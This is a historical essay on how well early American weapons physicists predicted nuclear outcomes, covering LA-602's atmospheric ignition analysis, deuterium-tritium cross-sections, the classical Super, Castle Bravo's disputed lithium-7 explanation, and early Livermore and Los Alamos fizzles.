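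Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after Trinity, so the report may differ from the earlier calculations. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The reaction they considered most dangerous was between two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured its cross-section, the effective area that the nuclei present to each other, so they assumed a pessimistic value of about 2 barns. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for reactions of this kind.

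Very hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. The radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, however, and reached about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. The report also argued that the bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air to that temperature, and that if a far larger bomb did, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

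This prediction succeeded in a different way from the critical-mass estimates. The physicists did not know the nitrogen cross-section, but an upper limit was enough to answer the question. The weak point is the assumption that the cross-section could not exceed 2 barns. A nucleus can have a cross-section far larger than its own area when the approaching particle is slow. For slow neutrons, for example, the fission cross-section of uranium-235 is nearly 600 barns. The assumption is much safer for nuclei as heavy and fast as the nitrogen in this calculation. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory reached the same conclusion for both the air and the oceans. They calculated that igniting even an ocean with twenty times the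 actual share of deuterium would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists for checking but criticises how they did it. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to go ahead. He thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was, given how badly the same laboratory later miscalculated Castle Bravo. I think he is right about the procedure. The physics was sound, but in 1945 only a handful of people could judge that.

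### Deuterium and tritium

Deuterium nuclei can fuse with each other or with tritium. Almost everyone was surprised to find that, at the energies that matter for a hydrogen bomb, the reaction with tritium is about 100 times as likely, and the bomb depended on this difference.

*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) traces the early work on fusion between deuterium and tritium. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Konopinski suggested that tritium might be useful, and the Manhattan Project then paid Purdue University to measure the reaction. In 1943 the Purdue group found such a large cross-section that, one of its members recalled, Bethe "simply did not believe our results" for a time. In 1945–46 Egon Bretscher and Anthony French repeated the measurement at Los Alamos with a few cubic centimetres of tritium gas, at lower energies closer to those in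 a bomb. French remembered "an absolute rain of pulses" on the oscilloscope, which they at first took as a sign that the equipment was breaking down.

Deuterium and tritium fuse far more readily because of a resonance. When they meet, they can briefly form a single nucleus of five particles, which has an energy level only about 0.05 million electronvolts above the combined energy of the two separate nuclei at rest. Chadwick and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted this level's energy without measurements. The problem was clearly missing data, and a small experiment was enough to supply it.

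A clue had been in print since 1938, when Arthur Ruhlig of the University of Michigan fired deuterium at deuterium and noticed some unusually energetic neutrons. He suggested that his experiment was making tritium, some of which then fused with more deuterium, and called this second reaction "exceedingly probable". Chadwick and colleagues found no later paper that cited the observation. Konopinski probably knew of it, since he recalled learning from pre-war work that the reaction had a larger cross-section. But Ruhlig reported one high-energy event per 1,000 ordinary ones, while modern calculations give between one and ten per million. A reasoner who had read everything would have known to measure the reaction, but could not have taken a reliable cross-section from his paper.

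### The classical Super

Teller wanted to use a fission explosion to ignite deuterium, and the burning would spread through as much fuel as the designers added. Historians call this first concept the classical Super. The 1942 Berkeley meeting had concluded that one method of making a fusion weapon "can be guaranteed to work".

The Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, could not be tested at first because it would need tritium to start, and making enough would take years. Los Alamos turned to calculation, and in December 1945 the Super became the first problem run on ENIAC, a pioneering electronic computer. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) describes the aim as finding how much tritium the Super would need. These first calculations were simplified, partly for secrecy. In *Making Light of the Light Elements*, the historian Anne Fitzpatrick observes that the scientists recognised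 computing as an obstacle before they recognised tritium as one.

The physics was much the same as in LA-602. Burning deuterium has to produce energy faster than it loses it, and radiation again carries a great deal away. But this time the gains and losses were so close that the designers needed good values for both, not just an upper limit. Soviet physicists had the same trouble with a similar scheme called the Tube. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), they could calculate one important coefficient, for the energy that passes between electrons and radiation, only to within a factor of 1.5 or even 2.

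In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated the temperature of the fuel step by step to see whether it would rise or fall. According to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, they found that keeping the fuel hot would take unrealistic amounts of tritium, and that the Super would fizzle with the amounts Los Alamos could get. Fermi and Ulam then found that the burning would not spread properly through the deuterium either.

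In his 1952 *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe called the calculations by Fermi and Ulam "not definitive" and wanted a full computer calculation to settle the matter. He also noted that more accurate measurements in 1951 had lowered the fusion cross-sections, which strengthened the case against the Super. (He probably meant deuterium fusing with deuterium, because the same group's values for deuterium and tritium went up at low energies.) He thought the work of 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 hydrogen bomb programme was wrong, unless the computer calculation gave a surprising result.

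Theorists rejected the classical Super, a design that might otherwise have led to an expensive fizzle. They relied on measured cross-sections, and reached their conclusion only after several years and some bad early calculations. The conclusion remains untested by any explosion because nobody built a classical Super.

Theory also misled the hydrogen bomb's designers. Fermi had concluded that compressing the fuel would make no difference, and Los Alamos made little progress until early 1951, when Ulam proposed a design based on compression and Teller improved it. *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's opinion that Teller had "thought of something everyone should have known". If Garwin was right, the delay came largely from missing reasoning, and more full-scale tests of the old idea would not have helped much.

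### Ivy Mike

The new design went from proposal to explosion in under two years. Ivy Mike, the first full-scale test of a thermonuclear device, succeeded at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. Chadwick calls the computers of the time primitive and says success was not assured.

Still, the laboratory had experimented with fusion before Mike. In May 1951 the Greenhouse George test showed that a fission explosion could ignite fusion fuel, in this case a mixture of deuterium and tritium, although it did not test the complete arrangement used in Mike. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Weapon Development* calls George the first thermonuclear proof-of-principle test. The designers also had the new cross-section measurements and years of experience with fission explosions like the one that would set Mike off.

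They also had the advantage that Mike did not have to be a usable weapon. The National Security Archive (2015) gives its estimated weight as 82 tons. Because the device didn't have to fit into an aircraft, its engineers could build in more margin, which matters because a fission stage that falls slightly short can fail to ignite the fusion stage.

It is hard to say how much luck was involved. A design with a 60% chance of working will work at the first attempt more often than not, so we cannot tell from a single success whether a design was that uncertain or almost certain to work. A successful explosion also does not prove that the designers could calculate yields accurately, because a thermonuclear device with a large enough margin can work even when its calculated yield is badly wrong.

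## Castle Bravo and the disputed lithium-7 explanation

The United States carried out the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, sixteen months after Mike. The device worked, but its designers had badly miscalculated its yield. The explosion released 15 megatons, about 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and is still the largest American nuclear explosion. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

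The usual explanation for Bravo's prediction error is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction in lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel. Bates and Chadwick call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). Both work at Los Alamos, which designed the device. If they are right, the error was still serious, but nobody knows exactly what caused it.

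### What the designers expected

Published accounts differ slightly on the predicted yield. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6 megatons, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 6 to 7. The actual yield was therefore two to three times the prediction. Before the test, planners put the most likely yield at 6 megatons and the expected range at 4 to 8.

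For safety, the designers also estimated how large the explosion could possibly be. Ben Diven, the project leader for the Bravo device, recalled that the yield slightly exceeded even this "maximum credible yield" (*Interview with Benjamin Clinton Diven, April 12, 2005*).

The written records suggest otherwise. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954, eleven days before the explosion, giving an upper limit on the yield that Los Alamos had calculated at the request of the scientists running the test. The book concludes that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise", because the designers had thought a yield that large was possible. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already based the safe distances for aircraft on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. A message sent at the time is better evidence than a memory from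 51 years later. The designers probably misjudged the most likely yield but estimated their margin of error correctly.

They had good reason to allow for a large error. Los Alamos added the Bravo device to the test series late, and Diven thought it was probably finished less than a year after the theorists first believed they could design it. Part of Diven's job was to get numbers from Carson Mark, the head of the Theoretical Division, in time for the people building the parts. Mark used to hide from everyone who wanted numbers, hoping to finish one more calculation.

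The prediction for Mike had been much more accurate. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers expected 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and got 10.4. One obvious difference between the two devices was the fuel.

### How lithium-7 could raise the yield

Mike burned liquid deuterium, which needed a bulky refrigeration system. Bravo used lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. The lithium was there to supply tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Tritium is expensive to make in a reactor, but lithium can produce it inside the weapon during the explosion.

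Natural lithium is 7.6% lithium-6, and nearly all the rest is lithium-7. The designers were counting on lithium-6. When it absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

Bravo's fuel was enriched in lithium-6, but Diven recalled that it still contained more lithium-7 than lithium-6. In the standard account, the designers treated this lithium-7 as nearly inert.

It isn't inert when the neutrons are fast enough. Fusion between deuterium and tritium releases a neutron with about 14 million electronvolts of energy:

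²H + ³H → ⁴He + n

If this neutron hits a lithium-7 nucleus, it can break the nucleus apart and carry on at a lower speed:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The new tritium can then fuse with deuterium, which releases another fast neutron. The slowed neutron can still react with a lithium-6 nucleus and make more tritium.

The surviving neutron can greatly increase the supply of tritium. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. That neutron can make at most one replacement with lithium-6 alone, but it can make two if it hits lithium-7 first. According to the standard account, Bravo therefore had far more tritium than its designers had planned for, burned more of its fuel, and released more than twice the expected energy.

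The nuclear physics here is correct. Designers of fusion power plants want to use the same reaction to produce tritium. Bates and Chadwick dispute how much the reaction contributed to Bravo.

### What the participants remembered

Bates and Chadwick trace the popular version partly to Richard Rhodes's book *Dark Sun*, which quotes Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos. Agnew was the project engineer for Castle Romeo, the next test after Bravo. In *Harold Agnew’s Interview (1994)*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told Rhodes that "we had the wrong cross-section". He blamed the physicists' method of measurement, which was to look for the tracks of recoiling protons in photographic emulsion. He said this missed low-energy reactions completely.

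Rhodes had interviewed Marshall Rosenbluth, one of the theorists behind Bravo, the day before. In the museum's *Marshall Rosenbluth’s Interview*, Rosenbluth also attributed the mistake to an aspect of lithium's behaviour that nobody had thought of, and remembered the yield as about twice what was expected. Diven gave a similar explanation in 2005.

All three men were well placed to know what Los Alamos believed, but they were speaking 40 or 50 years later, and their accounts do not quite match. Diven described the reaction above, in which lithium-7 breaks into helium and tritium. Agnew described one in which a neutron knocks another neutron out of lithium-7, leaving lithium-6. Agnew also had to ask whether Bravo's yield had been fifteen megatons or ten.

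Diven was more cautious about the cause than most later writers have been. He thought lithium-7, "along with other factors", had doubled the yield, and he did not know whether the designers had allowed for some of lithium-7's other reactions.

None of the three described a calculation that separated the effect of lithium-7 from everything else that might have gone wrong. Bates and Chadwick found the lithium explanation in internal Los Alamos documents too, so the laboratory evidently believed it, but they found little documentation of how anyone had reached that conclusion.

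### Measuring the lithium-7 reaction

Physicists had studied lithium-6 for years before Bravo. In 1937 Hans Bethe put its cross-section for making tritium from slow neutrons at 900 barns, close to the modern value of 938. Lithium-7 was harder to study because it makes no tritium from neutrons below about 3 million electronvolts. At 14 million electronvolts it makes tritium about ten times as readily as lithium-6 does, but few laboratories had a source of such fast neutrons. Bates and Chadwick date serious interest in lithium at this energy to 1953.

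By coincidence, one of the first journal papers on the subject came out on the day of the Bravo test. In it, G. M. Frye of Los Alamos estimated a cross-section of 50 millibarns for one of the ways a 14-million-electronvolt neutron can make tritium from lithium-7. The modern value for all of these ways combined is 302 millibarns.

In July 1954 R. G. Thomas, also at Los Alamos, estimated the cross section of the whole reaction at 325 ± 75 millibarns. He came close to the modern value using mostly existing measurements. Some came from experiments in which physicists surrounded a source of fast neutrons with a sphere of the material being studied. They compared the neutrons coming out with and without the sphere to see how the material slowed, absorbed or multiplied them. Thomas combined such measurements with theory to work out how much of the effect in lithium-7 came from the reaction that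 makes tritium.

A direct measurement soon confirmed his estimate. Late in 1954, M. E. Wyman exposed lithium to a known number of neutrons, extracted the tritium and counted its radioactive decays. The result was about 300 millibarns.

Los Alamos could probably have made Thomas's estimate before Bravo, because the sphere method had been in print since January 1953. Bates and Chadwick also argue that physicists should have expected lithium-7 to produce tritium, because they already knew enough about how its excited states decay. Diven thought the people doing the measurements had simply overlooked the reaction, and recalled that they found it very quickly once they had a reason to look. So even if the standard account were true, a small experiment or a careful look at earlier ones would have revealed the problem without a full-scale test.

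The timing probably helped the lithium explanation gain acceptance. Bravo released more than twice the expected energy, and within five months the published figure for a relevant cross-section had risen by a factor of more than six. Part of that rise came from comparing one branch of the reaction with the whole of it. Still, anyone looking for the cause of the extra yield had found a real mistake that would make the predicted yield too low, though not necessarily by enough to explain the difference.

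### The 2024 recalculation

Los Alamos scientists recalculated Bravo's yield with modern codes. Bates and Chadwick report that lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to the yield. They accept that calculations in the early 1950s treated those reactions very crudely. But because the reactions contributed little, their crude treatment cannot explain why the predicted yield was wrong by more than a factor of two.

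The result contradicted the long-held view at their own laboratory, so they asked Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, to check it. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

A little arithmetic gives an idea of how large the contribution from lithium-7 would have had to be. Let *Y*(*s*) be the yield that a code calculates when the lithium-7 cross-section for making tritium is *s* times its real value. Then *Y*(1) is the yield with the reaction included, and *Y*(0) is the yield with the reaction switched off. If leaving out the reaction explains the whole error, then

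*Y*(1) / *Y*(0) ≈ 15 / 6 = 2.5

If the lithium-7 reaction explains the gap between the predicted 6 megatons and the actual 15, switching it off should remove about 9 megatons, or 60% of the yield. The share would be 53% if the prediction had been 7 megatons and 67% if it had been 5, so in each case the reaction would be hard to describe as not very significant. Its full contribution would have to be even larger if the 1954 calculation already included some tritium from lithium-7.

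Bates and Chadwick are much less sure what did cause the error. They speculate that other parts of the calculation were deficient, perhaps the equations of state. This is plausible because fusion fuel burns faster when it is denser, so a designer who underestimates how far the fuel will compress will tend to underestimate the yield. But they offer no calculation to support this, and they think the real reason "may never be fully understood".

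Bates and Chadwick call the lithium-7 explanation "false" in their abstract, but in the main text they write that their calculations do not support it. The more careful wording describes their evidence better, because all of it comes from simulation.

### Checking a classified calculation

Outsiders cannot examine these simulations. Spivey (2026), in *An academic approach*, lists two papers on the subject, one by Bates, Chadwick and three colleagues and the other by Rambo. Both are in *Weapons Review Letters*, a classified Los Alamos journal, and readers need a security clearance and permission to see them. The public paper does not give a number for lithium-7's contribution, explain how the scientists isolated it, or show how close the modern codes come to 15 megatons.

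Chadwick is the associate laboratory director responsible for simulation, computing and theory at Los Alamos, so he is in a position to know the codes but also has a professional interest in people trusting them. However, Los Alamos gains little from replacing a tidy explanation of an old mistake with an admission that it does not know the cause.

A more serious worry is that the laboratories tune their codes to past explosions, possibly including Bravo. If a code was tuned to Bravo, its agreement with the measured 15 megatons would be weak evidence that its physics is right.

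The argument about lithium-7 depends less on this agreement than it might seem. Tuning a code to make *Y*(1) equal 15 megatons does not automatically make *Y*(0) nearly the same. The scientists calculate the effect of lithium-7 from the difference between two runs, and they can take the cross-section from laboratory measurements that don't involve bombs.

Tuning could still distort the difference. Suppose the real device was so close to the point at which its fusion fuel would burn poorly that a modest amount of extra tritium greatly increased the yield. A badly tuned code might place the device well away from that point and make lithium-7 look unimportant. The public evidence cannot rule this out.

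Livermore's check makes it less likely that the result came from a bug or a poor approximation in one laboratory's code. The check is not completely independent, because both laboratories have learned from the same American tests. Rambo also worked on the same problem as the Los Alamos team, so a mistake in the description of the device could have affected both results.

But the old explanation can be right only if the codes are badly wrong. If they attributed a hypothetical 10% of Bravo's yield to lithium-7, the true share would have to be about six times as high to account for the whole error. Both laboratories would have had to make roughly the same large mistake about a reaction that physicists now understand well. Bates and Chadwick are therefore probably right that lithium-7 was not the main cause, but readers cannot check the size of its contribution. Los Alamos could remove much of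 the doubt by publishing *Y*(0) as a fraction of *Y*(1).

### The other Castle tests

Bravo was not the only Castle test to exceed its predicted yield. The table compares the yields planners expected with those in the *CASTLE Series Fact Sheet Draft*. The expected yield for Yankee is a revised figure.

| Test | Date (1954) | Expected yield (Mt) | Expected range (Mt) | Actual yield (Mt) | Actual ÷ expected |
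|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 1 March | 6 | 4–8 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 27 March | 4 | 1.5–7 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Union | 26 April | 3–4 | 1–6 | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 |
| Yankee | 5 May | 9.5 | 7.5–11.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |

All four yields exceeded their expected ranges. The other two tests in the series were Koon, a Livermore design that fell far short of its predicted yield, and Nectar, whose 1.69 megatons was within its expected range.

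Romeo is the best evidence for the old explanation. Agnew recalled in his interview that his device used unenriched lithium and "worked gangbusters". Natural lithium is more than 92% lithium-7. If the designers had wrongly discounted lithium-7, Romeo should have exceeded its predicted yield by an especially large factor, and it did. Bates and Chadwick do not discuss Romeo in their public paper.

Union is a problem for the old explanation that the designers overlooked lithium-7's contribution. Its fuel was highly enriched in lithium-6 and contained relatively little lithium-7, yet the device released about twice the expected energy. If lithium-7 caused the error in Bravo and Romeo, something else must have raised Union's yield.

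A single mistake that affected all four tests would be a simpler explanation. Los Alamos designed all four devices, and all of them used lithium deuteride, a compound its designers had much less experience with than the deuterium in Mike. If they had underestimated how far lithium deuteride would compress, for example, they could have underestimated all four yields, but their prediction for Mike would not have been affected. This would fit Bates and Chadwick's suggestion about equations of state, although they do not say which material they mean.

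The pattern is too rough to prove this. The four devices differed in more than their lithium, the expected ranges were wide, and Union's yield was only 15% above the top of its range. Lithium-7 may also have added to Romeo's yield on top of a shared error. But the comparison does show that changing the fuel could have caused the problem without lithium-7 being to blame, so the fact that predictions went wrong when lithium fuel was introduced doesn't necessarily mean they left out a nuclear reaction.

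The Castle series also can't show whether the new cross-section would have fixed the predictions, because its last test was on 14 May, two months before Thomas produced his estimate. A better check would be to repeat the original 1954 calculations for Bravo, Romeo and Union, changing only the lithium-7 cross-section. If this brought the predictions for Bravo and Romeo close to their actual yields and left Union's almost unchanged, the lithium-7 explanation would look much stronger.

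Los Alamos may already have some of the evidence. Spivey's list of papers in the classified journal includes new calculations of Castle Union by Noah Braun. The results of these calculations are not public either.

### The explanation since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of Bates and Chadwick or an independent confirmation other than Rambo's. Chadwick did not return to the question in his 2026 article on the origins of the hydrogen bomb.

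Popular online accounts of Bravo still give the old explanation, attributing the extra yield to lithium-7, and writers on catastrophic risk have used the story as an example of a scientific oversight. Brookings gave a vaguer version in 2014, ten years before the new calculations, blaming scientists for not realising how much the lithium fuel would contribute. Los Alamos National Laboratory's short summary mentions a new kind of fuel and a miscalculated yield but doesn't name a reaction, so it fits either explanation.

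The lack of a rebuttal is only weak evidence that other specialists agree. Anyone challenging the calculations properly would need access to the classified papers and might have to publish in the same classified journal.

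## Failed designs in the early Livermore and Los Alamos test series

Four of the six Castle tests released far more energy than planners expected, but Koon, on 7 April 1954, released only 110 kilotons when its designers expected about a megaton. It was the third nuclear device fired by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, and all three had fizzled. Los Alamos, which was older and much more experienced, also had some failures.

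Fizzles are more worrying than oversized explosions for anyone hoping to build a weapon without testing it. The oversized Bravo explosion was a disaster for the people downwind, but the device worked.

### Ruth and Ray

Livermore opened in September 1952, after Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, argued that the hydrogen bomb programme needed a second laboratory. An anniversary history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its first director, Herbert York, wanted it to be a "new ideas" laboratory. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, instead describes novice designers trying to rework ideas that Los Alamos had bypassed.

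Ruth, fired in Nevada on 31 March 1953, tested whether uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen, could lead to smaller and more efficient bombs. It was also meant to provide information about fusion. Ray, fired eleven days later, tested a variation on the same idea. According to *Nuclear Weapons Testing at the Nevada Test Site* (Hopkins and Killian, 2011), a history published by the US Defense Department, Los Alamos had pursued this concept in the 1940s and rejected it as unpromising. Hopkins and Killian think the physics was interesting but the concept was clearly a risky choice for a new laboratory's first design.

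*Oops, Livermore fizzles* (Ramos, 2020) gives the expected yields of Ruth and Ray as around 1 to 2 kilotons. Ramos is a Livermore physicist who also wrote a classified history of the laboratory's weapons programme. The official yield of each test is 0.2 kilotons, but Ramos puts Ruth's at about 80 tons. The prediction for Ray may have been only 0.5 to 1 kiloton. On any of these figures, both devices released less than half the expected energy.

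Ruth was so weak that it left about half of its 300-foot steel tower standing. Los Alamos scientists joked that Livermore should get a larger bomb or a smaller tower.

The height of the tower shows how unsure the designers were. When a safety official asked for the largest possible yield, a Livermore engineer answered 30 kilotons, at least fifteen times what the laboratory expected. Hopkins and Killian add that the calculated yield kept changing while Livermore prepared the shot.

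Ramos saves his full explanation of the failures for a book, but in a comment below his article he says that one big problem was the lack of equations of state for hydrides. This problem had already perplexed Richard Feynman during the war, and physicists at RAND, a research organisation, did extensive calculations to try to solve it. If Ramos is right, the designers knew what they were missing but estimated it badly.

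To help find the source of a wrong prediction, the test crews also measured alpha (*α*), the growth rate of the chain reaction. Before the material starts to blow apart, the number of neutrons *N* grows roughly as

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(*αt*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *t* is the time since then. If *α* is too low, the designers have probably misjudged the nuclear constants or the state of the material. If *α* is right but the yield is low, the mistake probably concerns something that happens later. Another measurement, the transit time, runs from the firing signal to a chosen stage of the chain reaction.

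Ruth's explosion was too weak to trigger many of the instruments, but the most important ones, including those that measured alpha and transit time, still gave useful data. Ray's key measurements also worked. Hopkins and Killian do not publish the measurements, so outsiders cannot use them to check Ramos's explanation.

### Koon and the cancelled Echo test

Livermore planned two thermonuclear tests for the Castle series, Koon and Echo. According to *Koon* (Ramos, 2020), both began with Teller's return to the classical Super, which theorists had largely given up by 1951. Ramos has asked physicists who worked with Teller why he returned to it, and they are not sure either. As the laboratory's calculations improved, the designers made so many changes that Teller worried about the purity of the original concept. They settled on two devices, with Echo staying close to Teller's idea and Koon following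 the calculations.

The encyclopedia article *Castle Koon* instead describes the Koon device as a two-stage weapon with a highly innovative fusion stage. The accounts may be compatible if the changes had made Koon very different from the Super.

Livermore had no proven fission device, so it borrowed one from Los Alamos to set off the fusion stage. That device seems to have worked. By one account, about 100 kilotons of the 110-kiloton yield came from fission, nearly all of it in the Los Alamos device, and only 10 from fusion.

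The instruments recorded an unexpectedly long delay between the fission explosion and the start of fusion. According to *Castle Koon*, analysis after the shot attributed the delay to neutrons from the fission explosion, which had heated the fusion stage too early. The article describes this as a simple design defect unrelated to the fusion stage's unusual features. Ramos gives no cause in his public account. His paper on the subject, "The Koon Event: Hitting Rock Bottom", is in the classified journal whose contents Spivey lists.

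Koon's predicted yield was 0.33 to 3.5 megatons. Its actual yield was a third of the lower bound, so the designers had misjudged their own uncertainty as well as the most likely result. For Bravo, Los Alamos had at least calculated an upper limit high enough to include the actual yield.

York cancelled Echo, which angered Teller. According to the test organisation's records, the cancellation came on 12 April, five days after Koon, because Koon's data had removed the scientific need for the second shot. *Castle Koon* says the Echo device had the same flaw. Livermore had therefore learned enough from Koon's failure to avoid a second one, and Teller's version of the idea was never tested.

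### What Livermore changed

The failures put the new laboratory in danger. After Ruth and Ray, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, tried to restrict Livermore to supporting Los Alamos tests. After Koon, he again proposed making Livermore subordinate to Los Alamos in weapon design. Isidor Rabi, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, called Livermore's work in the Castle series "amateurish".

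John Foster, 32, and Harold Brown, 27, were now largely responsible for Livermore's designs. *Mr. Innovation* (Ramos, 2020) describes how they jointly announced to the staff that they were abandoning the line of research Teller had set. Teller wanted to test another hydride device, but Foster thought it would also fail and chose a completely different fission design.

Foster's computer codes were unproven, so he relied on experiments with conventional explosives. He got help from Los Alamos, where Carson Mark put him in touch with the head of an experimental division. When the designers were unsure whether they had enough plutonium, they added a little more. They then worried that a technician's hands might reflect enough neutrons to start a chain reaction during assembly, so they tested this by remote control, using ten pounds of spare ribs from a local butcher in place of the hands.

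The device, called Cleo, exploded in Nevada in 1955 with a yield slightly above the prediction. Foster attributed the difference to the extra plutonium. Cleo was Livermore's first success, with a new design that the laboratory had never tested at full scale before.

Ramos is a little generous in writing that there were no more total debacles after Foster and Brown changed course. Yuma, a Livermore device fired in the Pacific in 1956, yielded only about 200 tons, and RallyPoint's *the only footage of a nuclear bomb fizzle* describes the film of the test as the only public footage of a fizzle. But by the end of the decade Livermore had developed the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, so its early record was a poor guide to what its designers could do with more experience.

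### Low yields at Los Alamos

A Los Alamos test had a very low yield before Livermore existed. On 19 October 1951, the countdown for Buster Able reached zero and nothing happened. Four men climbed the tower to disarm the device, not knowing whether it might still go off, and found that a misaligned electrical connector had blown a fuse. The fault had nothing to do with the nuclear design.

When Able did explode, on 22 October, its yield was tiny. *Buster-Jangle* (Meade, 2021) lists it as below 0.1 kilotons, following the official record. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial online reference, gives a predicted yield of 200 tons and an actual yield of less than one pound of TNT, and calls the test a fizzle.

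Hopkins and Killian, citing a secret committee document from 1952, describe Able as a physics experiment rather than a dud or a fizzle, and say its result did not particularly surprise or disappoint Los Alamos. The Buster series was meant to compare calculations with the behaviour of several new arrangements of fissile material, so the laboratory may well have learned what it wanted to know. A device with such a low predicted yield was also probably near one of the cliffs that JASON described.

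Still, Hopkins and Killian also describe Ruth and Ray as physics tests, and call their performance disappointing. Hopkins had been a senior test official at Los Alamos. If Able's predicted yield really was 200 tons, it was a fizzle by the definition used for the other tests, even if nobody at the laboratory minded.

Some Los Alamos devices with more practical aims also fell short of their predicted yields. Nancy, in 1953, yielded 24 kilotons when the designers expected 35 to 40. They modified the design before a later test, Simon, which yielded 43 kilotons. Franklin, in 1957, reached only 7% of its predicted yield, but a modified version then worked. The table lists these tests with the Livermore failures, using the official yields for all but Franklin.

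| Test | Date | Laboratory | Expected yield (kt) | Actual yield (kt) | Share of expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 22 October 1951 | Los Alamos | 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Below 50% |
| Nancy | 24 March 1953 | Los Alamos | 35–40 | 24 | 60–69% |
| Ruth | 31 March 1953 | Livermore | 1–2 | 0.2 | 10–20% |
| Ray | 11 April 1953 | Livermore | 1–2 | 0.2 | 10–20% |
| Koon | 7 April 1954 | Livermore | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
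| Franklin | 2 June 1957 | Los Alamos | 2 | 0.14 | 7% |

The expected yields for Nancy and Franklin come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, so they are less certain than the measured ones. If the expected yields are right, Los Alamos could still mispredict a yield by as large a factor as Livermore had, even after twelve years of full-scale testing.

### How often predictions missed badly

If a bad miss is a yield at least twice the prediction or at most half of it, then Able, Ruth, Ray, Koon, Franklin and probably Yuma were too low, and Bravo and Romeo were too high. That makes eight bad misses, or nine with Castle Union, whose expected yield is uncertain. The official list has 188 American tests from 1951 to 1958, after which the country stopped testing for almost three years, so between 4 and 5% of the tests were bad misses.

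This is roughly double JASON's informal guess that 2% of all American tests surprised the experts. A higher figure makes sense for the early tests, but the two are not strictly comparable because JASON was counting surprises of every kind.

The true failure rate for new designs was probably well above 5%. Many of the 188 tests used designs the laboratories already understood, to study the effects of an explosion on buildings, equipment or troops. Others were safety experiments, in which the designers hoped for little or no nuclear yield. Counting these tests as successful predictions of a new weapon's yield overstates how accurate the designers were.

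Counting only the Buster-Jangle, Upshot-Knothole and Castle series gives a very different rate. They had 24 tests in total, about 20 of them mainly for weapons development. Six or seven of those 20 were bad misses, or 30 to 35%. This rate is almost certainly too high for the 1950s as a whole, because these series include the decade's best-known failures.

Secrecy makes it hard to narrow the gap. The official list gives the measured yields but not the predictions. Hopkins and Killian explain that even the maximum predicted yield, which designers found by trying a range of values for uncertain inputs, is generally missing from the unclassified literature. Most of the available predictions come from memoirs and unofficial references, which pay more attention to dramatic failures than to tests whose yields were off from the prediction by a factor of two.

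Upshot-Knothole, the series that included Ruth and Ray, may have had further misses. The yields of "a number of" its devices differed enough from expectations to worry Los Alamos about the designs it was preparing for Castle, so it added an eleventh shot, Climax, to investigate. Hopkins and Killian do not list these devices or say how large the differences were.

The government could settle much of this without describing any weapon by publishing only the predicted yields from its test handbooks, which would allow a proper count. Before Buster-Jangle, for example, Conrad Longmire and Ted Taylor of Los Alamos calculated the yield, alpha and transit time for every shot and put them in a handbook for the test staff.

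### Cheap tests or unavoidable ignorance

One explanation for the failures is that the laboratories tested often enough to tolerate them. In 1951 Bradbury and William Ogle wrote that Los Alamos had used test explosions to supplement its theory and experiments ever since it had enough fissile material to spare. They thought the new Nevada site had made this method very effective. Aircraft dropped four of the Buster bombs in nine days. By 1953 the schedule had slowed to what one test director called a "more leisurely" pace of one shot every six or seven days.

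When a full-scale test is that easy to arrange, it can be quicker to explode a doubtful design than to argue about it. York seems to have reasoned this way before Ruth. Ramos says York thought that Livermore needed experience with testing and that Teller's hydride was as good an idea as any.

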